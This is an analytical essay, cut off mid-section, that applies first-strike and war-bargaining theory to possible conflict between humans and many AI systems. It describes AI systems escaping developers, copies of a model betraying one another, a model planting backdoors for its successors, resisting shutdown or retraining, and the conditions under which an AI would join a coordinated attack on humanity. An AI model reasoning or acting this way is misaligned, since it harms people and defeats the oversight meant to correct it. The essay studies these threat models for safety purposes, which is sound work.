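# First-strike reasoning when the adversary is many AI systems with different goals

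## What is a first strike, and why do models of it assume a single adversary?

A first strike is an attack meant to disable an opponent before it can attack or retaliate. A decisive strike is one that leaves the victim unable to recover or resist. Both ideas come from nuclear strategy. By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and American strategists began to ask whether either might use its weapons first and avoid retaliation. Much of the theory they founded tries to explain how two parties that both prefer peace can still end up attacking.

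Some philosophers and lawyers now apply this theory to artificial intelligence (AI). They consider AI systems that are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers and users do not want, and that are strong enough to fight for those goals. They ask whether people or the systems would then have reason to strike first. The models built to answer this question have two players, humanity and "the AIs". But the AI side could consist of many systems from rival companies, with goals that conflict with one another as well as with human goals. Whether the theory's conclusions hold in that case depends on which steps of the reasoning require a single opponent.

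### How fear of attack becomes a reason to attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 paper for the American defence think tank RAND, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two rational players can frighten each other into a war that neither wants. He reprinted the analysis in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), where it begins with a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. Or he may think the householder suspects him of wanting to shoot. Each further layer of suspicion seems to add another motive, so a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself might grow until it does.

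Schelling built a model to test whether two sides' fear of a surprise attack by the other would lead them to attack. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. Since peace is the best outcome for both, neither has a basic reason to attack. He then gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, whether from irrationality, by mistake, or because its real preferences differ from these payoffs. Both sides know both chances.

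If each player's chance of unprovoked attack is 0.2, a player who holds back can expect 0.64, because the probability that neither attacks is 0.8 × 0.8 and the possible gains and losses from a stray attack cancel out. A player who attacks can expect only 0.4, which is the 0.8 chance of catching the other off guard multiplied by 0.5, the value of a successful surprise, so both hold back. If the chance is 0.8 on each side, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack at once. In general, if *h* is the value of a successful surprise, peace holds as long as each player's chance of unprovoked attack stays below 1 − *h*, which is one half here. If either player's chance exceeds that threshold, both attack, because the threatened player has to and the other player knows it.

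When two calculating players know the odds, the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing to the original danger, which surprised people who took the burglar story at face value. That danger is either enough to start a fight or it is not, and both players can see which.

The spiral returns when fear changes how likely a player is to attack, without any decision to do so. A nervous householder's shaking hand frightens the burglar, whose fright makes the householder's hand shake more. Schelling's military version is a warning system that can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an attacking aircraft. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will act on weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to start a war by mistake. The other government then has reason to act on weaker evidence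 too. Both would be safer if they agreed to wait for stronger evidence, but neither can easily check that the other has complied, since compliance depends largely on how long somebody will wait to be sure.

Schelling briefly mentions another way a spiral can start, one that applies directly to divided adversaries. If a group votes on whether to attack, its members have different thresholds of alarm, and chance affects who is present, then the probability of a majority for attack rises with the members' estimate of the danger. The group can therefore enter a spiral that a single calculating decision-maker would recognize and avoid, even when every member is rational.

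Schelling also gave a page to cases with more than two players. In his example, two armed watchmen patrol the same dark building, where there may also be a burglar. Both would gain from agreeing to be less ready to shoot on sight, but the possible burglar limits how much either will lower his readiness. The more parties that might attack, the weaker the incentive for any pair to make such an agreement. Schelling also cited the strategist Arthur Lee Burns's idea that a mischievous third party could provoke a war between two others through an act they cannot trace.

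### Why the power to hit back calms both sides

A party has second-strike capability if it can retaliate effectively after absorbing a first strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter complained that people discussing deterrence confused it with matching the enemy's bombers and rockets. Weapons that a surprise attack can destroy on the ground don't deter that attack, so deterrence depends on the forces that would survive.

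Schelling makes the same point with the gunfights of the Old West. With revolvers, either man could kill the other, but it was not certain that both would die, so the man who drew first had the advantage and each had reason to draw. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain from drawing early, and neither would have much cause to fear that the other might. On this account, a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can strike first and destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and equal arsenals do not guarantee that.

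Schelling accepted some odd conclusions that follow from this. Protecting weapons matters more than protecting cities. Two hundred bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 of which a tenth would survive. A country that does not intend to strike first should be glad if its enemy's missile submarines are hard to find, because an enemy who feels secure has less reason to rush into an attack. Larger arsenals can also be more stable than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country owns 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200. If it owns 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. Schelling warned that this arithmetic is too simple to justify an arms race, but it does show why disarmament does not necessarily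 bring stability.

A secure force also gives a government time. If the government knows its weapons will survive an attack, it can wait to find out whether a radar blip is a missile or a seagull. Schelling's 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War* recommended survivable forces as protection against war started by accident, false alarm or mischief, as well as against deliberate aggression.

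Retaliation requires a target as well as a surviving weapon. Schelling compared the nuclear balance to an old custom in which parties who distrusted each other handed over hostages to guarantee a promise. With missiles, each side can hold the other's population hostage while they stay at home. The comparison works because each government values something the other can reach.

### Why rational parties fight at all

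War destroys lives and resources, so there should usually be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. The central puzzle in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is what stops them from finding that deal or keeping it.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, gives a compact version of the model. Two parties, A and B, dispute a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes what is left. Suppose each has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each party. Their expectations add up to only 0.8 because fighting would destroy the other 0.2. Any peaceful split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore leaves both better off than war. (Goldstein's printed formula for this range contains a slip, but these figures follow from his assumptions.) Fearon proves that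 such a range always exists if the parties do not enjoy gambling with the stakes, the issue is divisible, and both recognise the true probability of victory.

Missing information can hide the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. If fighting would destroy 20% of the pot, each side will refuse an even split once it puts its own chance of winning above 62.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 is half the pot. They cannot both be right, and in principle they could correct the error by sharing what they know. Fearon explained why they often do not. Each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each can gain by exaggerating that strength or sometimes by concealing it. Before the war of 1904, Japan had much better intelligence than Russia about how the Japanese army would fare. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced that it would do well,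 and a convincing explanation of how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

The other obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer to fighting fails because they cannot trust one another to keep it. Two kinds of attack arise from such problems, and people tend to confuse them in everyday speech.

A pre-emptive attack is one launched because an enemy attack seems imminent. Fearon pictures two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, and repeated dealings do not help, because a man shot in the back has no later round in which to retaliate. The problem gets worse as the first-strike advantage grows. Let A's chance of winning be *p*<sub>f</sub> if it strikes first and *p*<sub>s</sub> if it strikes second, and let *c*<sub>A</sub>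 and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the damage war does to each side, as a share of the stakes. No peaceful split is self-enforcing if *p*<sub>f</sub> − *p*<sub>s</sub> is greater than *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Suppose A wins 70% of the time when it strikes first and 30% when it strikes second. If the damage to each side is 0.25, both will respect a split that gives A between 0.45 and 0.55. If it is only 0.1, at least one side would gain by attacking under any split.

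A preventive attack, by contrast, responds to an opponent that is slowly growing stronger. The declining party would rather fight now than bargain later from weakness. On Fearon's reading, it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear a future attack. The rising party might promise moderation, but once it is strong, nothing holds it to the promise. In his model, *δ* is the weight each party gives to the next period relative to the present one, *c*<sub>B</sub> is the cost of war to the declining party B, and the rising party's chance of victory goes from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>. Preventive war becomes rational for B when *δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)². This condition is easier to meet when the parties give more weight to the future. With *δ* at 0.9, the whole stream of future stakes is worth 10, and even if war would cost B a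 fifth of that, a rise in its rival's chance of victory from 30% to 70% is far more than enough to make preventive war rational.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in history than pre-emptive ones. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but he finds no sign that Europe's leaders thought the advantage of going first was so large that one side would always attack. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to overcome. He is also sceptical of Schelling's spiral. If each side wants to attack only when it expects the other to, he argues, talking ought to settle the matter, and it is far-fetched to suppose that a few states, typically two, could not manage that. This is a good objection for Washington and Moscow, but it depends on there being few parties.

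Later work has revised the theory without replacing it. Fearon had allowed that some issues might be impossible to divide, but Robert Powell (2006) argued that these cases are also commitment problems. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular dispute turns violent is partly a matter of chance.

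### One mind per state

All of these models treat a state as a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of goals, whatever its internal divisions. Fearon acknowledges this in a footnote, where he says that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, but that the phrase is clumsy.

He defends the assumption by arguing that nobody can say how much irrationality or domestic politics contributes to war without first working out what rational, undivided states would do. Goldstein adds that forecasts of future conflicts can draw on relative power and incentives, whereas there is little point in speculating about the motives of particular future leaders or interest groups.

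Treating a state as a single actor still leaves out a considerable amount. Leaders may gain from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, a mechanism that Fearon calls very important but sets aside. Some disputes look indivisible only because of domestic politics. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a quarrel over who should take the Spanish throne. In principle the candidates could have taken turns, but no court or public would have accepted that. Schelling observed that the people who take part in a government's decisions in a crisis differ in their values and in their estimates of the enemy, and that the outcome may depend on who is in the room or whether somebody has finished a particular study. He concluded that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, or even for all the important ones it can foresee.

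Treating a state as a single adversary is usually a tolerable simplification, because a government in the end issues one order and its armed forces mostly carry it out. A collection of AI systems with different developers and goals has no such chain of command.

### Humans against "the AIs"

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein (2026), is the fullest attempt to put AI into this framework. It starts from AI systems' legal status as property. A company that owns a misaligned system has good reason to switch it off or retrain it, and courts, police and if necessary the army will back the owner. The system has good reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goal once somebody has deleted it or changed the goal. Because so many people would side with the owner, the system could be in conflict with everyone.

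They restrict the analysis to systems of moderate power, roughly human-level with wide margins either way. People can simply control weaker systems, and much stronger ones might have nothing to fear from people. In between, each side chooses between two moves. To "attack" is to try to stop the other from pursuing its goals for good. On the human side this includes shutdown, retraining and total control, so an ordinary business decision to retire a product counts as an attack. To "ignore" is to leave the other side alone and get on with one's own aims. The payoffs, with the humans' figure first, are these:

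| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, and because the table is symmetrical, the same holds for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack, for a total value of 2,000, when mutual restraint would have produced 6,000. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two players each choose sensibly and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The exact numbers do not matter as long as their order stays the same.

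Salib and Goldstein state four assumptions behind that order:

- A successful attack pays, because the winner gains the resources that the loser would have used.
- Attacks destroy value, through spending on weapons, collateral damage and the risk of a counterattack.
- Conditions are offence-dominant, so that attacking is better than waiting and having to defend.
- Mutual attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does.

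Offence-dominance is an especially important assumption because relaxing it can change the game. Suppose a lone attack brought the attacker 2,500 instead of 5,000 because the victim could still hit back. Each player's best response would then be to match the other's choice, whether that was to ignore or to attack. The game would have two stable outcomes, mutual peace and mutual attack, and the players' expectations would decide between them. Theorists call this an assurance game, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the situation could be modelled that way. It could also be modelled as a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is the worst outcome for each player, so each would rather give way than fight. Salib and Goldstein prefer the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many lawless situations and is the hardest to escape. Their proposed escape is to give AI systems legal rights to make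 contracts and hold property, which works by raising the value of peace.

The article also relies on second-strike capability when it argues that each side should aim to disable the other permanently, because an opponent who survives a limited attack may regroup and retaliate. It concedes that a reader who doubts the threat of retaliation could doubt this step. Retaliation therefore has to be dangerous enough to make a limited attack unwise, while an all-out attack still has to be worth 5,000. Both can be true, but only if an all-out attack destroys the capacity to retaliate that a limited one would leave intact. That is easy to imagine for a single AI system in a single data centre, but the article does not establish it for AI systems in general, or for humanity.

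The model has only two players, which Salib and Goldstein call a simplification. They point out that classic studies of war also treat whole nations as single players. But they suspect the assumption may be accurate for early human-level AI, since identical copies that coordinate would amount to one decision-maker. The table can't be used to test this, because it has one column for an attack by "the AIs" and one figure for what they gain. It doesn't allow for a system that stays out of the attack or show which systems would receive the 5,000.

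### Goldstein's three causes of war

The matrix also excludes bargaining, since the players can only attack or ignore each other. Goldstein, writing alone, adds bargaining and asks why people and AI systems might fail to reach a deal. He names information failures, power shifts and missing focal points as causes.

On information, he notes that test scores for AI systems cannot be converted into odds of military victory, that there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from, and that engineers cannot infer a system's plans from how they trained it. He recognises that uncertainty alone would not eliminate the bargaining range, because two parties can be equally unsure and still agree on the odds, so he also needs to claim that they would disagree. His reasons are that AI systems may weigh evidence in unfamiliar ways, that each side would have room to bluff, and that many people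 think of AI as a docile tool and so treat human victory as certain. The last reason seems the most solid, because people will not negotiate with an opponent they don't believe exists.

Power shifts between people and AI systems can create a motive for preventive war. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to keep growing as developers spend more on data and computing, sometimes in sudden jumps, and to grow faster as AI systems help improve AI. Sudden jumps worry him most, because an earlier paper by Fearon found that rational parties can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. Some of the things that people and AI systems would need to bargain about are themselves sources of power, most clearly an off-switch. A system that accepts one becomes weaker in every later dispute, so it has little reason to trust a promise about how people will use it. Humanity, as the declining party, has a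 motive to strike early, and the AI side, foreseeing that, has a motive to strike even earlier.

Missing focal points affect how far a war would spread once it had begun. A focal point is an option that players converge on without communicating, because it stands out. In human wars, rivers, coastlines and the line between conventional and nuclear weapons have been focal points. Goldstein treats the choice between limited and total war as a coordination game, in which each player's best move is to do what it expects the other to do. Mutual limited war is worth 0.4 to each side and mutual total war 0.1, while a side that goes all out against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and leaves the opponent with nothing. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to show restraint too. Shared focal points give each side that confidence, and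 they work best when both sides have the same kinds of thing to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Schelling's exchange of hostages would then be one-sided, because humans would have no equivalent civilian targets to threaten.

None of the three causes is defined in terms of how many AI systems there are. Goldstein thinks his analysis covers a lone superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker ones, and a union or government of AI systems that differ from one another. He writes that the structure of the agents "will matter less than the structures of the game they are playing."

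This is reasonable for a party that already exists and can act. A coalition that can fight as one faces the same temptations as a single state, and most of the history behind the bargaining model concerns states that were coalitions of some sort. But the claim assumes that the party exists, and one of Goldstein's own remedies suggests that he thinks this assumption matters. He proposes building AI systems on a wide range of architectures, so that they think differently and find it hard to act together. If that would work, whether there is a two-player game at all depends partly on the make-up of the AI side.

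## When do many AI systems count as one adversary?

It makes sense to model a group of AI systems as one player if they want the same outcome and can coordinate to bring it about. Salib and Goldstein rely on both conditions when they suggest that copies of an early human-level AI would amount to one decision-maker.

Sharing a goal is not enough to make many AI systems one adversary, and neither is being able to coordinate. If they share a goal but cannot coordinate, they may wait for one another indefinitely or attack piecemeal. Systems that coordinate well but want different things form a coalition, which can split over who gets what. If each system can predict what the others will do, they can coordinate even when people have cut every channel between them.

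How far a group meets these conditions depends on how its members are related. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and all instances of a model share its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model responds. Developers and their customers also fine-tune models (train them further on narrower material), so one original can have many variants. A lineage is a family of models descended from the same developer's training line, including successors. Rival developers train their own models separately.

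| | Shared goals? | Mutual prediction? | Communication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instances of one model** | Likely, unless the goal refers to the instance itself or comes from its instructions | Very good when they face the same situation | Easy if one operator links them |
| **Fine-tuned versions of one model** | Depends on how deeply fine-tuning changes goals | Good, but worse the more the training differs | Often limited, since they may work for different customers |
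| **Successive models in a lineage** | Uncertain, because developers keep methods and data but also change them | Later models can study earlier ones, which can only guess about their successors | Mostly one-way, through code or files left behind |
| **Models from rival developers** | Least certain, despite overlapping training text | Partial | Only through channels that their work happens to provide |

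### Copies can be rivals

Two people who each want to be president would describe their goal in the same words, but they want different outcomes. Philosophers call such goals indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. Two AI instances with identical weights can also want different outcomes for this reason.

Suppose a developer plans to test two copies of a model, keep whichever does better, and delete the other. Each copy wants only to keep running, which is worth 1 to it, while deletion is worth 0. Each has an even chance of doing better, so taking the test is worth 0.5 to each. They could instead try to escape together, with a 60% chance that both get away and a 40% chance that the developer deletes both. The attempt is worth 0.6 to each, so both prefer it to the test. But if only one copy reports the plan, the developer will keep that copy and delete the other. If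 both report it, the test goes ahead. A copy that informs gets 1 instead of 0.6 if the other stays silent, and 0.5 instead of 0 if the other informs too. Informing is better either way, so the copies face a prisoner's dilemma even though they are identical, and the escape fails. The same can happen if each copy wants a high reward for itself and places no value on the other's.

Now suppose that both copies want somebody to prove a certain conjecture, and neither cares which of them proves it or which survives. A copy that stays under the developer's control has a 10% chance of getting to work on the conjecture and proving it, while an escaped copy is sure to prove it. The joint escape is then worth 0.6 to each copy and informing is worth 0.1, so neither informs. If one copy could raise the other's chance of escape to 80% by staying behind to distract the developer, either would volunteer,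 even knowing that the developer would delete it.

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. A footnote distinguishes a model that cares about being the one to solve a maths problem from a model that cares only that the problem gets solved. Carlsmith also considers models that value their own survival whatever goals they end up with, but he thinks it is speculative to expect this particular goal.

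There is a little evidence that current models express self-regarding preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and inferred the trade-offs from their choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that of some people. These results do not settle whether "its own" refers to one instance or to every copy of GPT-4o. The preference would give the copies a reason to stick together if it covers all of them, but not if it covers only one instance.

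Identical copies might cooperate even if each copy's goals concern only itself. In the escape example, each copy can reason that the other has the same weights, faces the same choice and will probably decide the same way. The likely outcomes are then that both stay silent, with an expected value of 0.6 each, or both inform, with an expected value of 0.5 each, so they should stay silent. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, since neither copy's choice causes the other's, but a strike would depend on how AI systems actually reason.

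Some models do respond to similarity in this way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports experiments in which nine language models played a prisoner's dilemma and were given a score for how similar the other player was. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with cooperation rising in between. Wording mattered, since some models cooperated much less when told about differences instead of similarities. Three models cooperated even when they knew only that a score existed and not what it was, so it is doubtful that they were reasoning carefully about the other player's likely choice.

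Telling a model that it is playing against itself changes its behaviour, but does not reliably make it cooperate more. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. The researchers told models that they were playing against either themselves or "another AI agent". In one two-player version, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 generally contributed less when told they were facing themselves. When four instances of the same model played together, however, Sonnet 4 contributed more.

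### Why advanced systems might be alike

The first reason to treat different models as one party is that successive models in a lineage may share a goal. Carlsmith, writing in 2023 about what were then hypothetical models, imagines that GPT-6 has a chance to hide a backdoor in some code, which GPT-8 could later use to escape. Suppose training has given GPT-6 some strange goal, and GPT-6 expects similar training to give GPT-8 the same one. GPT-6 then has a reason to plant the backdoor even without a deal or any hope of getting something in return, because GPT-8's success would advance GPT-6's own goal.

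GPT-6 can have a reason to help GPT-8 even if their goals do not match exactly. For example, it might value its own victory at 1, GPT-8's at 0.3 and continued human control at 0.1. Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much closer to those of GPT-8, or of a model that another laboratory trained in a similar way, than to those of any given human. He regards this as one of the more worrying routes to a takeover. But he also says that different training may shape AI motives strongly, and perhaps make them differ more than human values usually do. His comparison with a given human is also incomplete, because GPT-6 would have to compare GPT-8's victory with a world that people run, where a system might do tolerably well by its own standards.

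In a 2020 discussion of "homogeneity" that Carlsmith cites, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger gave mainly economic reasons to expect advanced AI systems to be alike. Training a leading model costs far more than running it, so most organisations will license or copy an existing one. Those that compete will imitate whatever method has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Each generation of AI will also help build the next and may pass on its flaws. If this is right, all advanced systems will be aligned or misaligned to roughly the same degree, and misaligned ones could find it easy to wait and turn on people at the same moment.

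Salib and Goldstein add that the first human-level AI may crowd out investment in others. There is little sign of this so far. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compared 105 models from more than twenty laboratories, including recent releases from the leading American and Chinese companies. The crowding-out argument concerns what happens after one developer builds human-level AI, so a crowded market beforehand does not refute it. But investors would have to change their behaviour considerably for the prediction to come true.

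The weak point in Hubinger's argument is the step from similar methods to similar goals. Even if every developer used the same algorithm, they would fine-tune their models for very different jobs. Hubinger expects fine-tuning to direct a capable general system toward a task without changing its ultimate goals. Critics reply that whether a system is aligned depends heavily on its fine-tuning, so a coding agent and a companion chatbot might become misaligned in different ways. They also point out that humans are built very similarly and still fail to strike bargains.

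Instances of a single model may also have different goals because they receive different instructions. One instance may negotiate for a buyer while another negotiates for the seller, so each has a different principal, the person or organisation it acts for. If a model's goals come mainly from instructions, its instances have as many goals as they have principals. If training has put a misaligned goal into the weights, every instance has that goal, whatever its user asks for. The instances count as a single adversary only if they share such a misaligned goal and it is strong enough to override their instructions.

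### What shared training text can do

Rival developers train their models on much of the same public text, which includes a great deal of discussion of AI, from science fiction about murderous machines to technical papers on how models might deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such material affects how a model behaves.

The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied only what the training text contained about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. Two more learned from ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one model and behaving well for the other.

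The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. In one scenario, the model had to decide whether its successor should be loyal to the developers' goals or to its own, which is close to Carlsmith's story about GPT-6. The researchers had written the invented documents to match one set of questions, and kept a second set back to see whether any effect carried over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

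| Training text | Matched questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The benefit of the positive documents lasted through the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action on 9% of the matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The harm from the negative documents did not last, and after the same further training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one.

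This finding gives some support to the idea that unrelated developers could unintentionally produce models with a common disposition, since ordinary text about AI made models choose misaligned options more often. It also supports the opposite conclusion, because changing about 1% of the text made two otherwise similar models behave very differently. Rival models will therefore be alike only as long as their developers make similar choices about data. And a tendency to pick the worse of two written options falls far short of a goal that several systems could pursue together.

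### How alike models are now

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, when random guessing would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, when random guessing would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, although the models may have seen some of the answers in training.

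It is hard to say how much of this agreement is surprising, because even unrelated models agree more often when some questions are easier than others. Suppose two unrelated models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, both will be right or both wrong 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each has a 60% chance on the rest, each still scores 80% but they match 76% of the time. An analyst who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra eight percentage points for a connection between the models.

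Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data, allowing for the difficulty of the questions. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative. But when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have a lot in common, those models appeared unrelated, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as a hard one. Adding other companies' models made OpenAI's appear related again. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether difficulty or similarity between models explains the agreement on that leaderboard, and they prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. A figure like 60% therefore doesn't measure how close a group of models is to being one actor.

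Shared errors could still lead many AI systems to attack at about the same time, if they all overestimated their chances in the same way. This would be a correlated failure, in which many systems misbehave at once for a shared reason, with or without an agreement. The people under attack might mistake it for a coordinated strike, but the systems would have no common plan and might well get in one another's way.

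Evidence on whether AI systems share values is mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew larger, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* has models choose between two people, companies or countries, with questions such as whose growing influence they would welcome more. Parikh reports that the models' rankings are nearly identical.

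Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, found much more disagreement. They gave twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI about 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user wanted a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing would halve IT costs. On more than 70,000 of the requests, most of the models diverged substantially. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility and Gemini emotional depth, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Even Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, which come from the same developer and generation, disagreed sharply on over 9,000 requests. The researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, so these totals are weak evidence of how often the models disagree in everyday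 use. They do show that models which rank countries in the same order can make different choices when two things they value conflict. None of these studies examined what the models would do with power, which a coalition of attackers would eventually have to agree on.

Models also differ widely when they play games against one another. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. They scored similarly in coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted cooperation better than its size or generation did. Anthropic's four most capable models all fell between 69% and 71.5%, which is consistent with a developer's line of models having a stable character.

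Other lineages changed a lot. Google's Gemini Flash models went from 8% cooperation to 57% over a few releases, so a model that expected its successor to behave as it does would have been badly wrong about Gemini. Affonso also reports a fall at OpenAI from 50% to 1.5%, but that comparison is between small models of different sizes, and the larger GPT-5.4 was at 48%. Some partners would be reliable only up to a point. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds of a ten-round game but always defected in the last, when nobody could punish it.

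Models seem to be most alike when nothing is at stake. When Parikh asked his 105 models to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", so two answers drawn at random would match about nine times in ten. When asked for any word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer still tended to choose the same alternative. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

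Goldstein worried that people and AI systems would lack shared focal points. AI systems may share many with one another, which would help them settle on the same time or target without communicating, even if they wanted different things from the attack. However, Parikh did not ask the models to match one another's answers, and their agreement was much weaker on some subjects. When asked to name a virtue, the models gave the most popular answer, "honesty", only 23% of the time.

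## How does the decision to strike change when one AI system cannot succeed alone?

An AI system that cannot defeat humanity alone has to consider what other AI systems will do as well as what people will do. Even if it would gain a great deal from a successful attack, it might hold back for years because it expects the others to hold back. It might also join an attack despite doing fairly well under human control, because it expects the attack to win and does not want to be on the losing side.

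### The condition for joining

Suppose there are *n* AI systems and an attack succeeds if at least *k* of them take part. One system is deciding whether to join, and *M* is the number of others that will. If it joins, the attack succeeds as long as *M* is at least *k* − 1, because the system itself makes up the number. If it abstains, the attack succeeds only if *M* is at least *k*. Its payoffs are:

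| | Attack succeeds | Attack fails or never happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | *s* | *f* |
| **Abstain** | *b* | *c* |

If the system attacks and wins, it gets *s*, its share of the victory minus what it loses in the fighting. If it attacks and loses, it gets *f*, which probably means deletion or retraining. If it stays out and people remain in charge, it gets *c*, whatever it can achieve under their control.

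The bystander's payoff, *b*, is what a system gets if it stays out and the others win. Of the four payoffs, *b* is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what the winners want. If they share the bystander's goals, the bystander benefits without taking any risk, and *b* may be higher than *s*. If they see it as a rival for computing power, they may delete it, and *b* may be as low as *f*.

Joining is the better choice if

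*s* × P(*M* ≥ *k* − 1) + *f* × P(*M* < *k* − 1) > *b* × P(*M* ≥ *k*) + *c* × P(*M* < *k*),

where P is the probability that the system assigns to each event. The formula is easier to follow if one sorts the possibilities by how many others join:

- If fewer than *k* − 1 others join, the attack fails whatever this system does, and joining costs it *c* − *f*.
- If exactly *k* − 1 others join, its choice decides the outcome, and joining gains it *s* − *c*.
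- If *k* or more others join, the attack succeeds without it, and joining gains it *s* − *b*. This is a loss if bystanders do better than attackers.

Salib and Goldstein's two-player matrix contains only the case in which the choice is decisive, because "the AIs" need nobody else's help to attack.

### Splitting the AI side in two

In Salib and Goldstein's matrix, when people hold back, peace is worth 3,000 to the AI side and a successful attack is worth 5,000. They give no figures for a divided AI side, but halving theirs can illustrate one. Suppose the AI side is two equal systems that must both attack to succeed. Peace is then worth 1,500 to each, and a joint attack is worth 2,500 to each. Suppose also that if only one attacks, people destroy it, so it gets 0, and leave the other in peace, so it still gets 1,500.

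| | Other system joins | Other system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Join** | 2,500 | 0 |
| **Abstain** | 1,500 | 1,500 |

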